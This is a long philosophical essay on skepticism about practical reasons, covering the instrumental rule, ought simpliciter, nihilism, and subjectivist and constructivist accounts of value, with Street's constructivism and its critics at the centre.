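Hampton's argument does not establish Ruth's "ought", since someone who believes in one categorical rule need not believe in two. Korsgaard goes further in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), arguing that nobody can be required to pursue the means to an end unless some ends are required. If a man's end is just whatever he most strongly desires, then when he doesn't take the means, he simply desires something else more. To say that he has *failed*, we need to think of him as committed to the end. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, likewise reads her as holding that choosing an end involves endorsing a normative principle. Korsgaard looks for the required ends in the value of humanity.

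The inference that some ends are required looks too strong. Suppose a man decides to count the blades of grass on his lawn, then skips half of them out of boredom while still meaning to get the right total. He seems to be doing the job badly, though nobody has to count grass. The skeptic can say that the man is failing by his own standards, the only ones involved. Korsgaard would ask why he should care about a standard he set himself a minute ago.

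Even if the exception succeeds, it does not yield an ought of *maximising*. In *The Myth of Egoism*, Korsgaard points out that the means-end rule does not determine which ends to give up when they conflict. A husband may want an affair that would destroy his marriage and also want to stay married. The rule applies to both ends. To conclude that he ought to give up the affair because he would get more of what he wants overall, we need the further principle that overall satisfaction takes priority over the satisfaction of any one desire. She compares this to John Stuart Mill's argument that because each person desires his own happiness, the sum of everyone's happiness is desirable, even though perhaps nobody desires that sum.

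Some people would answer that the husband does not *really* want the affair. Korsgaard allows that a person who picks up a glass of white vinegar, thinking it is vodka, does not really want to drink it. But it is absurd to say this of everyone who wants something that is bad for them. If our real desires always matched our overall satisfaction, nobody could knowingly act against the principle, so the principle would describe how we act without guiding us.

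Decision theory gives the skeptic a better answer. A utility function represents preferences between whole outcomes, including any sacrifices, so a coherent agent does not need a separate desire to maximise utility. If the husband prefers marriage without the affair to the affair without the marriage, his utility function ranks them in that order. But this answer assumes that his preferences are coherent and that he ought to act on them when he is tempted not to. The means-end rule does not support either assumption, and a money pump gives him a reason to make his preferences coherent only if he minds the losses more than changing his preferences.

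### What the poisoner ought to do

Suppose a man intends to kill his uncle, and knows that arsenic would work and that nothing else in the house would. We can read the means-end rule in two ways:

- *Narrow scope*: if he intends to kill his uncle, then he ought to use the arsenic.
- *Wide scope*: he ought not both to intend to kill his uncle and to refuse to use the arsenic.

Since he intends to commit murder, the narrow rule implies that he ought to use the arsenic. The wide rule does not, because he can also comply with it by giving up that intention.

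The narrow rule is hard to believe. Finlay imagines a husband who intends to give his wife a sapphire ring, then finds he could get one only by stealing it. It would be sensible to drop the plan, but the narrow rule doesn't allow this. *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) adds that if intending an end gave us a reason to take the means, we could create reasons out of nothing. For example, a man with no reason to poison anyone could give himself one just by deciding to do it.

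A utility-function skeptic can escape some of these objections because he is concerned with preferences, not intentions. The husband probably prefers having no ring to being a thief, in which case stealing does not maximise his utility. And we usually cannot create preferences at will. But some poisoners, after considering everything, prefer a dead uncle and a full inheritance to any alternative. The skeptic has to say that such a man ought to use the arsenic. If this "ought" is more than a description, many people will find it harder to accept than Ruth's.

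Sam could fall back on the wide rule, but it would give him little advice. It forbids wanting an end while not taking the necessary means, without implying which of the two is wrong. Sam wants his car back and can get it only by shovelling, so he may either shovel or stop wanting the car. A father who sets out to rescue his child from a river, then gives up that goal to keep his new shoes dry, complies with the rule. The rule also applies to everybody, including people who do not care whether they comply, so it is a categorical ought of the kind that Sam said he could find no evidence for.

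Finlay thinks there is no such rule for Sam to follow. He argues that a real requirement must be both possible to break and evidently reasonable, and that no version of the means-end rule is both. A rule that people must pursue or give up whatever they *desire* is not always reasonable. Someone who values world peace, but believes the only way to achieve it is to slaughter half of humanity, can reasonably go on valuing it while doing nothing. A more reasonable version says that if you *intend* an end, you must either intend the means you believe are necessary or give up the end. But Finlay thinks nobody can break this rule, because to intend an end is to intend to do what it takes. Suppose a smoker resolves never to smoke again after midnight and lights up at one o'clock. Finlay cannot imagine that she lights up while still intending never to smoke after midnight. He thinks she has abandoned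 or changed the resolution, or deceived herself about the time.

Finlay's diagnosis fits many cases of weakness but seems too neat to fit all of them. A woman who means to finish her tax return by midnight, and knows that she must start now, may go on watching television without changing her mind about the goal or the need to start. Finlay would say that she must have lost sight of one of these or stopped intending to finish. He might be right, but his explanation is hard to distinguish from a decision to count nothing as a violation. His conclusion also doesn't help a skeptic who wants advice, because nobody needs to be told to follow a means-end rule that can't be broken. In place of that rule, *Against All Reason?* proposes that each desire creates its own requirement to pursue the means.

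### Facts about rationality without facts about value

Many skeptics would like to say that there are facts about how to choose rationally but none about what to value. Wei Dai (2014), in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, places this view in a list of positions that run from strong realism to none:

1. There are facts about what everyone should value, and most intelligent beings come to share those values.
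2. There are such facts, and most intelligent beings can discover them and find them motivating, but other motives compete with them.
3. There are no facts about what everyone should value, but there are facts about the right way to turn a person's emotions, drives and muddled intuitions into preferences.
4. There are no facts about that either, but each person would settle on one set of preferences after enough reflection, and can call these their real values.
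5. Reflection does not settle on anything, and may lead to different results depending on whether you had a cup of coffee first. But there are still facts about rationality, so agents who are already rational can call their utility functions their real values.
6. There are no normative facts at all, even about what is rational.

The list shows that there are many views between Ruth's and the denial of every ought. Sam, for example, could think that nobody has to value kindness but that there is a right way for him to work out what he himself values. On that view, he might be wrong about his own values.

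Someone who accepts only facts about rationality can learn from them how to maximise his utility function, if he has one, but not which utility function Maurice or the charity worker should acquire.

The skeptic also needs a reason to believe in facts about rationality but not in facts about value. *Realism and Rationality* argues that nearly all the standard objections to moral facts apply just as well to normative facts in general. If it is mysterious how there could be an act we ought to do regardless of what we want, it is also mysterious how there could be a way we ought to choose regardless of what we want. The skeptic might reply that people agree more about rationality than about morality. That is probably true of simple cases, but people disagree about what to choose in Newcomb's problem even when they agree about everything that would happen. Wei Dai suggests that there may be no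 decision theory that does better than every other in every situation, and no agreed way to decide which does best overall. If so, we might have to give up facts about rationality too.

### When standards conflict

Suppose there are several genuine kinds of ought. In Plato's story, a shepherd called Gyges finds a ring that makes him invisible, and he can use it to murder the king and take his place. Morally he ought not to, but let us assume that prudentially he ought to. Baker argues in *Skepticism about Ought Simpliciter* that there is no further fact about what he ought to do *simpliciter*, or full stop.

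Baker discusses two earlier arguments for this conclusion. David Copp asks by what standard one ought could outrank the rest. Morality comes first by moral standards, and self-interest comes first by the standards of self-interest, but neither result shows which comes first overall. If some third standard puts morality first, then that standard is supreme instead of morality. Baker thinks this argument fails, because a realist can say that one standard just is supreme and that nothing further makes it so.

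Evan Tiffany starts from the fact that we defend what we do by citing many different things, such as desires, laws, manners, beauty and our future interests. Any way of weighing these against one another seems to belong to a particular standpoint, and he doubts that any standpoint is privileged. He thinks a person can still side with morality, much as a hockey fan can support the Canucks without believing that some deep truth favours them.

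Baker's own argument is that nobody can explain what is special about an ought simpliciter. If we say that it has more authority than other oughts, we have to explain "authority". It might mean that Gyges ought to follow this ought rather than the prudential one. But prudentially, he ought to follow the prudential one, and saying that he ought *simpliciter* to follow the ought simpliciter is circular. Authority might instead mean that this ought will actually move him, but a strong enough desire would move him too, so this doesn't explain what is special about the ought.

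Calling it the ought that takes everything into account doesn't help, because two people can take all the same things into account and weigh them differently. If it instead includes every reason that any standard provides, not just moral and prudential ones, it also includes reasons from vile social conventions, since social conventions are standards too. A mafioso who has come to hate the Mafia would then have a genuine reason to torture an informer, because the Mafia's code requires it. Baker thinks this view is coherent but impossible to believe.

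The obvious reply is that we need an ought simpliciter to make up our minds, since Gyges knows what he ought to do by each standard and is still stuck. Baker answers that Gyges's difficulty is practical. He can't become king without doing wrong, and we need no further fact to understand his situation.

In *Ethics and the Question of What to Do*, Risberg discusses the kind of question Gyges is still asking. He borrows Matti Eklund's example of a community that uses a word "ought*" just as we use "ought", to guide and criticise conduct, but applies it to different acts. Should we do what we ought to do, or what we ought* to do? It doesn't help to answer that we ought to do what we ought to do, because we also ought* to do what we ought* to do. Risberg concludes that a person could know every normative truth and still wonder what to do. On his view, this remaining question has no true answer,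 and we settle it by forming an intention. He does not deny that there may be objective truths about what we ought to do, all things considered.

This describes how deliberation ends better than what people are trying to do while they deliberate. Sam could form an intention by tossing a coin, but he is looking for the right answer, as Enoch argued people generally are when they deliberate. Baker's claim that an ought simpliciter is only a philosopher's invention is also doubtful. People who have never read philosophy say things like "I know it would be rude to leave, but what should I do?" They do not seem to be asking about etiquette again, though Baker could say that they want help in choosing.

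If Baker is right, Ruth can't claim that morality has final authority. But Sam can't claim it for his utility function either, since "you ought to serve your utility function" is just another ought relative to a particular standard. Donald Hubin's *What's Special about Humeanism* (1999) examines whether the instrumental view deserves its favoured status. As Baker reports, Hubin accepts that instrumental rationality is in a sense just one standard among many, but finds it especially interesting because it determines what a person should do from that person's own point of view. This explains why Sam would be interested in it, but not why a saint who has learned to disregard her own preferences should go back to them.

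### Doing without any ought

The skeptic can avoid all these difficulties by denying that anybody ought to do anything. On this view, Sam shovels the snow because he wants his car, and doesn't claim that he ought to.

*Realism and Rationality* objects that this view seems to undermine itself. If there is nothing we should do or believe, then it is false that we should believe this view. But that does not make the view false, because a claim can be true even if nobody has any reason to believe it. For example, the number of hairs on Plato's head was once even or odd, though nobody had grounds for saying which. On this view, Sam can tell Ruth that her beliefs are false, but not that she ought to give them up or that he has given her a good reason to.

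The philosopher Bart Streumer thinks nobody can really believe there are no reasons. In *If Nothing Matters*, Kahane explains Streumer's argument in two steps. First, anyone who rejects reasons for action because irreducibly normative properties are too strange must also reject reasons for belief. Second, we cannot believe something while believing that we have no reason to believe it. Kahane doubts both steps, because reasons for belief may reduce to something less strange, and some people seem to believe in God while admitting that their reasons do not support this belief. He thinks that if we could see that an argument was sound, we would come to believe its conclusion whether or not we believed in reasons.

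### Whether nothing matters

The British philosopher R. M. Hare had a young Swiss guest who read Camus and fell into despair because he thought nothing mattered. Hare asked him what the word "matters" is for, and suggested that we use it to express concern about something, so we can always ask whose concern it is. The young man admitted he was concerned about many things, and by Hare's account he recovered.

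Parfit thought Hare had given him the wrong cure. Hare did not remind his guest that some things, such as suffering, really do matter, because he did not believe that things could matter in that way. Kahane points out a grimmer possibility, which is that Parfit is right about what the word means and Hare is right about the world:

1. Nothing matters objectively.
2. For something to matter is for it to matter objectively.
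3. So nothing matters.

Sam accepts the first premise, so whether he is a nihilist depends on the second, which Street rejects. In reply to Parfit, she agrees that nothing matters independently of anyone's attitudes but says that things can matter because creatures value them. If she is right, the old woman's safety matters from Ruth's point of view and Sam's car matters from his, and neither has to pretend. Parfit would say this changes the meaning of "matters". Ordinary speech does not clearly settle the dispute, since people say both that something matters to them and that it matters whether or not anyone cares.

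If nothing matters, the Swiss student has no reason to despair, because nothing is bad, including the fact that nothing matters. Kahane adds that the student would also have no reason to carry on as before. Mackie wrote that the lack of objective values is not a good reason to abandon our concerns, but if there are no reasons of any kind, there is no good reason to keep them either. "Nothing matters, so enjoy yourself" is then as invalid as "nothing matters, so kill yourself".

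Kahane thinks that a person who really believed nihilism would stop caring about much of what he cares about now. A bird-watcher who becomes convinced that bird-watching is worthless usually stops caring about it, and a nihilist is convinced that everything is worthless. He might keep his aversion to pain and his liking for food but lose his principles and long-term projects. At worst he might resemble certain patients with brain damage, who sit motionless for hours although they can move and speak. One of them explained after recovering that "nothing mattered". Kahane claims only that it is a mistake to assume that life would go on as usual, not that an argument would have this effect on anyone.

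He concludes that we have a reason to avoid believing in nihilism. If nihilism is true, we lose nothing by rejecting it, because nothing matters. But if we believe it and it is false, we may stop caring about things that matter. The argument resembles Pascal's wager on God's existence and has a similar weakness: it gives us a motive for not believing in nihilism but no evidence that nihilism is false, and few people can drop a belief because it would be convenient.

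Error theorists seem to go about their lives like everyone else, which looks like evidence against Kahane's prediction. He replies that most of them reject only moral values, and that a person can sincerely assert a philosophical view without fully believing it. His reply is fair, but it makes the prediction hard to test.

The prediction also depends on which comes first, caring about something or believing that it is worth caring about. Kahane assumes a realist account of what value judgments mean, and argues that on such an account our concerns largely depend on our beliefs about value. That is plausible for bird-watching, which a person might take up because he thinks it worthwhile, but less so for a mother's love for her baby. She probably did not come to love the baby by concluding that it was valuable, and if she became convinced that nothing has value, she would probably still look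 after it.

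## The view that value comes from what an agent values

A baby may be valuable because its mother loves it, even if her love does not rest on a belief that the baby is valuable. Subjectivists and most constructivists explain all value this way. They agree with Sam that there is no standard beyond what agents value, but unlike nihilists, they think some claims about what we ought to do are true because of our attitudes.

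On this view, an agent's valuing something makes it valuable, which is a stronger claim than that people tend to value what is valuable. A wine critic's preferences, for example, might match the quality of the wines perfectly without making any of them good. Sobel points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that subjectivists about well-being think a person's desires *make* things good for her, not merely that her desires vary with what is good for her.

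If a subjectivist says that wanting something gives a person a reason to get it, and that this is true whatever anyone thinks or feels, he has accepted an objective normative truth, just like a skeptic who keeps the means-end rule. To avoid this, he has to say that this truth also depends on our attitudes, that its dependence on them does too, and so on without end. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013) draws this consequence from Street's definition of antirealism, and adds that Bernard Williams and David Lewis, two of her main examples of antirealists, would then not count as antirealists. The endless series may be harmless, since the same attitudes might support every step.

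### Williams's bottle of petrol

In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic. He believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. His belief explains why he reaches for the bottle, but Williams denies that he has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, even though the man thinks he does.

On Williams's account, a person has a reason to do something only if he could become motivated to do it by deliberating soundly from the motives he already has. These motives include desires, loyalties, projects and ways of judging things. Sound deliberation corrects false beliefs, so a man who wants gin has no reason to drink petrol that he mistakes for gin. It also takes imagination, as when someone who vaguely wants an entertaining evening works out what would count as one. Imagination can also remove a desire,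 since a person may stop wanting something once he pictures what satisfying the desire would be like.

Sam can therefore be wrong about his reasons. If the old woman's son has sold the tow truck, the truck gives Sam no reason to shovel, however sure he is that it does. If Sam would find that he cared about the woman when he pictured her lying all night at the foot of the steps, he has a reason to help her that he hasn't noticed. But if nothing he cares about could lead him to help, Ruth is wrong to say that he has a reason to. She can still call him selfish, callous and a bad neighbour, since Williams denies only that this gives Sam a reason to be different.

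Williams argued that a reason must be able to explain an action, since people sometimes act for the reasons they have, and that nothing explains an action except through the agent's motives. A realist can accept this and say that an old woman's danger would move anyone who deliberated well, whatever they had cared about before. Williams asks how deliberation could produce such a motive without starting from another one. The realist answers that a person can come to see that something is worth doing and be moved by seeing it. Williams would call this conversion rather than deliberation. They disagree about what sound deliberation is, and the premise that reasons must be able to explain actions doesn't settle that.

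### Schroeder and the reasons everyone shares

Critics complain that accounts like Williams's leave callous people with too few reasons. In *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), Mark Schroeder tries to show that everybody can have the same moral reasons even if reasons depend on desires.

Suppose there will be dancing at a party tonight. Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley can't stand it, so the dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go but not for Bradley. Schroeder thinks that Ronnie's reason is the fact that there will be dancing, and that Ronnie's desire explains why this fact is a reason for him. He holds more generally that a fact is a reason for someone to act if it helps explain why the act would promote something they desire. An act promotes what someone desires if it makes that outcome even slightly more likely.

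This makes reasons very easy to come by. On Schroeder's account, you have a reason to eat your car, because it contains your recommended daily amount of iron. He accepts this result, but thinks the reason has so little weight that mentioning it would be misleading, and that we mistakenly believe such reasons don't exist.

If almost any desire can support a reason, some reasons may be supported by almost every desire. Someone who wants new shoes has a reason to have true beliefs, because false beliefs about shops, money or the size of his feet would get in his way. Someone who wants to climb a mountain has the same reason. It doesn't depend on any particular desire, so a person who stops wanting shoes still has it. Schroeder suggests that moral reasons are like this. He also denies that a reason's weight must match the strength of the desire that supports it, so on his view a weak desire can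 support a weighty moral reason. If Schroeder is right, Sam may have a strong reason to help that he has overlooked or underestimated.

The account is persuasive about true beliefs, but it is hard to extend to morality. The old woman's frailty would have to help explain why clearing her steps promotes whatever Sam wants. The tow truck provides a link, but without it we would need another between her safety and, say, his wish for a quiet evening. We might find a very weak one, but equally weak links will connect his desires to leaving the steps alone, so the account of weight has to explain why he ought to help. Schroeder explains weight by what people have reason to give weight to, and a critic can doubt that Sam's desires would ever lead to the answer Ruth wants.

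### Street's constructivism

Street, who defends a form of Humean constructivism, doesn't try to show that everyone has the same reasons. She begins with what she calls the practical point of view, which belongs to any creature that takes some things to be good or bad, required or optional. *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value* (Maclure 2020) quotes her: "Normative truth consists in what is entailed from within the practical point of view." On her view, a claim about someone's reasons is true if it follows from that person's other judgments about reasons, together with the plain facts.

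Maclure defends a version of this view, while Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, attacks it. Greif explains the view with Street's example of two simple organisms, one that values only survival and one that values only its own death. On this view, neither value is mistaken, because neither organism has any other value to test it against. If they come across a poisonous plant, the first has a reason not to eat it and the second has a reason to eat it, whether or not they know it is poisonous.

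For something to follow from a set of values, there must be rules about what follows from what. Street says these rules are part of what it is to value anything. If they were objective norms, she would have to give up her view. Suppose a woman says that she must get to Rome at once and knows that flying is the only way. If she adds, in full awareness, that she has no reason at all to get on a plane, Street thinks the woman does not really judge that she must get to Rome, just as someone who claims to be a parent but has no children is not really a parent.

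These rules allow people to be wrong about their own reasons. In another of Street's examples, Alex is deciding whether to smoke another cigarette. He thinks he has no reason to give up, but suppose the following is true:

1. Alex judges that he has conclusive reason to finish certain projects in his seventies.
2. He can finish them only if he is in good health then.
3. He will not be in good health then unless he stops smoking.
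4. So Alex has a reason to stop smoking.

The second and third lines are facts, and the argument works even if Alex does not believe them. If he believes them but still rejects the conclusion, he is wrong by the standard of his own values, and his doctor could know this before he does.

The conclusion is only that Alex has *a* reason, not a conclusive one. *Applications in Metaethics* uses the case of Beth to show why we can't simply strengthen it. Beth judges that she has conclusive reason to eat the bowl of chili in front of her, and also to live a long and healthy life. She doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. If conclusive reasons always carried over from ends to means, Beth would have conclusive reason both to eat the chili and not to eat it. Street gives priority to whichever judgment is more deeply the person's own, meaning the one that she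 holds more strongly and that is closer to the centre of her values. So Beth should leave the chili, and Alex should stop smoking if his projects matter more deeply to him than cigarettes.

This solution seems to need a norm that does not come from the nature of valuing. Greif points out that a man who puts his weaker love of smoking before his stronger concern for his health may be valuing badly, but he is still valuing. Greif also gives the example of a lesbian who has not come out, and whose sexuality conflicts with her religion, her fear of rejection and other values. Each of these is weaker than her sexuality, but nothing in the concept of valuing determines whether together they outweigh it. Street replies that a person's strongest and most central values are, in an important sense, who she is, so putting them first only ensures that we are asking about her reasons and not somebody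 else's. This reply works well for Beth, but less well for an addict who thinks his strongest craving is not part of who he really is.

*Applications in Metaethics* identifies a more basic gap. Suppose Ruth judges that Sam has conclusive reason to go to Rome, and flying is the only way to get there. Then by Ruth's lights Sam has a reason to get on a plane, but nobody would infer from this that he really has one. Street does make this inference when the judgment is about oneself, so that if Sam has a reason by his own lights, he really has it. That may well be correct, but it is a further claim about what gives people reasons, and it doesn't follow from an analysis of what it is to value something. Ruth can accept everything Street says about valuing and still deny that Sam's values give him reasons.

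Greif also doubts that constructivists can detect the mistakes their theory allows for. Suppose Alex sees that his values count against smoking, says "To hell with it!" and keeps smoking for good. He may be acting against his values, or he may have changed them, in which case he is not making a mistake. Greif thinks constructivists have no way to tell these apart. But there is other evidence besides his smoking. If he still saves money for his projects, envies healthy old men and is ashamed when he coughs, his values have probably not changed. There may be cases that no evidence would settle, and in those it is doubtful that there is a fact about his reasons.

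### Actual and ideal attitudes

A theory that bases reasons on attitudes must specify which attitudes count. The simplest answer is the attitudes people actually have. This need not imply that Williams's thirsty man, who mistakes petrol for gin, should drink the petrol, because he wants gin and drinking petrol won't get him any. Mistakes about means therefore give us no reason to look beyond actual desires. Reitsma (2026), in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, prefers a simpler form of subjectivism to an account based on what an idealised agent would want.

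Ignorance can affect ends as well as means. A boy may want to be a famous actor for its own sake, with no idea what that life is like. Many subjectivists therefore base reasons on what a person would want if he were fully informed. Enoch has asked what could justify this. We trust a watch only when it works properly, because there is a correct time that a broken watch would get wrong. A realist can similarly trust informed desires more, because people who know the facts are more likely to desire what is valuable. Subjectivists think nothing is valuable independently of what people desire, so they need another reason to prefer informed desires.

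They can reply that they want to know what the boy thinks of the actor's life, and so far he has reacted only to a fantasy of it. This justifies giving him accurate information, but not requiring him to be calm, kind or impartial, which would build our own values into the test.

Besides correcting false beliefs, information can remove desires that a person has reason to have. A man who vividly pictured every stage of digestion might lose his appetite, but he would still have reason to eat dinner. A fully informed traveller would not want a map, though a lost one has good reason to want one. Some subjectivists therefore ask what a person's informed self would want his actual self to do. But the informed self may be so different that his wishes seem like a stranger's. The actual person could reasonably ask why he should follow them, and a subjectivist can answer only by pointing to something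 that person already cares about.

In reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls made famous, a person compares the judgments he already makes about particular cases with his general principles, and revises whichever he is less confident of until they fit together. Maclure adds this method to Street's theory and applies it to assisted dying. Many people already accept that competent patients may refuse treatment that would save their lives, that doctors may put dying patients into a coma to relieve their pain, and that the right to life does not entitle doctors to override what patients want. Maclure thinks these judgments together support allowing assisted dying. Someone who accepts them but opposes assisted dying has to find a relevant difference or change one of his views.

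The method doesn't require an ideal stranger, but two people might start from the same judgments and reach different conclusions. One person might also reach different conclusions by considering the same arguments in a different order. Carlsmith asks what sort of inquiry this could be if its endpoint determines the truth. It could lead to "maximize bricks", and that would be the right answer simply because the process ended there.

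Mistakes in reasoning cause a related problem. Suppose a woman wrongly concludes that loyalty to an old friend is incompatible with her honesty, and so she stops valuing the friendship. If her reasons depend on her present values, she may no longer have any reason to visit her friend. Greif objects that this makes what is true for her now depend on her having reasoned badly. A constructivist could count only the values she would have reached without mistakes, but would then have to choose a starting point, because the values she held at fifteen and at fifty might lead to different results.

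If her reflection could go either way without any mistake, a subjectivist can say that she has reason to do whatever both outcomes support, and that nothing determines what else she has reason to do. This answer is consistent, and modest for easy questions. But if the outcomes differ on the questions she most wants to settle, she can't learn from reflection what she already had reason to do. She has to decide what kind of person to become, and she can't base that decision on values she doesn't have yet.

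### Why anyone should make their values systematic

If reflection is not helping us to discover independent moral facts, we may wonder why we should make our values fit together. Carlsmith gives the example of three claims that most people find plausible:

1. It is wrong to let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit.
2. It is permissible to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
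3. There is no morally significant difference between the two cases.

They can't all be true, so a realist infers that he has made a mistake. Someone who denies objective values may be tempted to ignore the inconsistency, rescue the nearby child and buy the suit anyway.

Carlsmith thinks this person misunderstands consistency by treating it as a taste, like stamp collecting, that he can weigh against his other tastes. No one can blame people who let nearby children drown, excuse people who buy suits, and also treat the two groups alike, just as no one can both buy a suit and not buy it. But consistency requires very little. The man who shrugs can keep his suit just by no longer treating the groups alike, without saying how they differ. It is harder to say why he should want a principle that *explains* the difference, especially if he might have to give up the suit to follow it.

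In *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, Zhao argues that if there are moral truths, we have some reason to prefer simple moral theories. Suppose there are ten kinds of act, such as injuring people and breaking promises, and each might be wrong or permissible independently of the others. That gives 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible combinations, only one of which matches the moral facts. But if a single feature, such as causing suffering, makes acts wrong, and there are eight candidates for that feature, there are at most eight combinations. If one of the eight matches the facts, and all the combinations on each view are equally likely, the facts are 128 times more probable on the simple view. Someone who began by thinking the complicated view ten times more likely should still end up favouring the simple one.

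In practice we have only fallible judgments about the ten kinds of act, so we have to weigh a theory's simplicity against how badly it fits those judgments. Realists can do this by asking which theory is more likely to be true. Zhao thinks that people who deny moral truth have no such common measure. Most people judge everyday cases without effort, while working out which act produces the most happiness can be extremely hard, so ease of use seems a weak reason for them to prefer simple theories.

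They might also object on moral grounds to any distinction that no more general principle explains, such as a slaveholder's distinction between black and white people. Zhao replies that every theory has to stop explaining somewhere, and that most of us are content to distinguish between friends and strangers, or between drowning someone and letting him drown, without a deeper explanation. Finally, someone might just like simple principles. Zhao thinks it would be wrong to condemn other people because of a personal taste they don't share, much as it would be wrong to insist on a film when all your friends want to go to the park.

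Zhao uses "realism" broadly, to include the view that moral truths depend on our minds, so his argument is not aimed at Street. She can say that there are truths about what Alex's values entail, and that consistent beliefs about them are more likely to be correct. But she probably can't use the argument for simplicity. If truths about value come from attitudes that evolution, culture and upbringing produced piecemeal, we should expect those truths to be messy. A theory that reduced them all to one principle would probably get Alex's values wrong.

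A different reason to be systematic, according to Carlsmith, is that it helps people understand what they are doing. A man might write in his country's founding document that all men are created equal, and yet own slaves. The conflict alone does not establish that he should free them, since he could give up the principle instead, but it does show that he was mistaken in thinking he treated all men equally.

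In another of Carlsmith's examples, you are eating pork when you hear that someone keeps his dog in a cramped metal crate, beats it and plans to eat it. You are horrified, but when you remember that farmers keep pigs in similar crates, you don't much mind. You might guess that the difference is soft fur, but then you imagine a hippo in a crate and mind that too. You learn something about what you care about from each test. You might discover that you minded about the pigs all along, or that your indifference depends on something you would be ashamed to defend.

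This is a better reason than a love of neat principles, because people who don't know what their habits add up to may be serving purposes they would reject. But it still depends on wanting to know. Carlsmith admits that we will eventually have nothing more to say to someone who says "whatever" to everything. The reason also supports an honest description of one's concerns more than a simple one. Someone who looks carefully and finds that he has many unrelated concerns has understood himself, and the argument doesn't require him to give any of them up.

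### Coherent eccentrics

Reflection can make a person's values consistent without making them sensible. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day, even though he knows the agony will be just as bad and will happen to him. Most people think he is irrational, yet his preferences may satisfy every axiom of utility theory, since his utility function can give no weight to pain on future Tuesdays.

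Street replied in a paper defending future Tuesday indifference. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she distinguishes two ways to imagine the man. In the first, his indifference ends when Tuesday begins. He is then in conflict with himself, because on Monday he arranges an agonising operation that he will try to escape on Tuesday. In the second, he remains indifferent during Tuesday. This version of the man, whom the post calls Indy, feels detached from his pain on Tuesdays, like a Buddhist monk walking over hot coals. Street thinks that once we picture this clearly, he no longer seems so irrational.

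The post objects that Indy does not really suffer on Tuesdays. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell that it was Tuesday because he had stopped minding his pain. To test whether he cares about the day or the suffering, the post describes a machine that will give him either moderate suffering on a Wednesday or the complete experience of intense suffering on a Tuesday, if necessary by convincing him that it is Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he is not indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man.

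Street's reply is still valuable because it explains why such cases can mislead us. We tend to imagine an ordinary person with one strange preference added, but an ordinary person has many other values that the preference would violate. A fully coherent person with that preference would be more like a visitor from another planet. But if he is coherent and chooses the machine on Tuesday, Street has to say that he is making no mistake, even if her explanation makes this easier to accept.

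Parfit's argument from agony does not depend on such an odd preference. Suppose a man knows that something will cause him agony next week. Even after thinking about it clearly, he has no present desire to avoid the agony, which would not interfere with anything else he wants. A theory that bases his reasons on his present desires implies that he has no reason to avoid it, even if he could do so by pressing a button, but Parfit thinks he obviously has one.

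A subjectivist can answer that anyone in agony desperately wants it to stop, so the man will have a strong desire next week that gives him a reason to press the button now. This keeps reasons connected to attitudes, but it bases the man's reason on a desire he does not yet have and does not care about. The old woman will also desperately want her pain to stop if she breaks her hip. The subjectivist has to explain why the man's future desires give him reasons regardless of what he cares about now, while hers give Sam none. The subjectivist can reply that the future desires are the man's own, but must add that this matters even for someone who doesn't care about his own future.

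If he sticks to present attitudes, he has to accept Parfit's conclusion and explain why it seems so wrong. He might say that nobody could be like this, because real people who say they don't care about next week's agony nearly always care about something the agony would spoil, or fail to imagine it. That explains our reaction well, but it does not give the imaginary man a reason to press the button.

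The hardest case for Street is the philosopher Allan Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula, who aims to make other people suffer as much as he can. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* describes a version who values torturing people for fun above everything else and whose attitudes meet every formal condition. On Street's theory, he has no reason not to torture people. The article notes that some philosophers consider this a serious problem for the theory.

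Street would again say that we are picturing the historical Caligula instead of the coherent one. The historical Caligula was a Roman emperor who presumably wanted admiration, loyal friends and a long life, and his cruelty probably made all three harder to get. If so, he had reasons to stop and was mistaken by his own standards. The coherent Caligula must care about nothing that torture would ever make him lose. Street can also say that we have every reason to stop him, because our reasons depend on our values, not his.

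Greif goes further and says that on this theory the coherent Caligula's conduct would be right. That follows only if an act is right whenever the agent has most reason to do it. Street could reject this and say that Caligula's conduct is wrong by moral standards, though he has no reason to follow them. But this reply will not satisfy anyone who thinks that Caligula has a reason to spare his victims regardless of what he wants.

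Realists have recently added the example of a man who wants to eat a car. He knows that it will be painful, that he won't enjoy it and that nothing good will come of it. A subjectivist's natural reply is that the man surely cares about his own well-being, so he is mistaken by his own standards. That reply works for anyone we are likely to meet. But if the realist insists that the man cares about nothing except eating the car, the subjectivist has to say that he ought to eat it. Schroeder's account doesn't remove the problem. It implies that the iron in the car gives everyone a reason to eat it, though a very bad one, whereas we want to say that this man has overwhelming reason *not* to.

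The car-eater is so strange that we might distrust our intuitions about him. It is harder to distrust our intuitions about a woman with anorexia who would rather starve than gain weight. Usually she also wants to live, see her friends and finish her studies, and she may be wrong about how she looks, so a subjectivist can explain why she has strong reasons to eat. But if her illness eventually destroyed those other values, it would also destroy her reasons to recover, at least on a theory that bases reasons only on her present attitudes. Most people would think that she still had those reasons and had only lost sight of them.

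### If we came to like cruelty

The same difficulty arises when the view is applied to everyone together. If things are valuable because we value them, cruelty would seem to become good if we all came to like it.

Street's theory implies that people who had come to value cruelty thoroughly enough would have reason to be cruel. Greif shows that this affects how we can judge our own pasts. Suppose a former member of the Ku Klux Klan now bitterly regrets having joined, though he has learned no new facts about the people he hated. If some of his old values counted against his racism, Street can say that he had reason to leave. But if his values were thoroughly racist, her theory implies that he had no conclusive reason to leave at the time and is wrong to think now that he did, because his reasons then depended on the values he held then.

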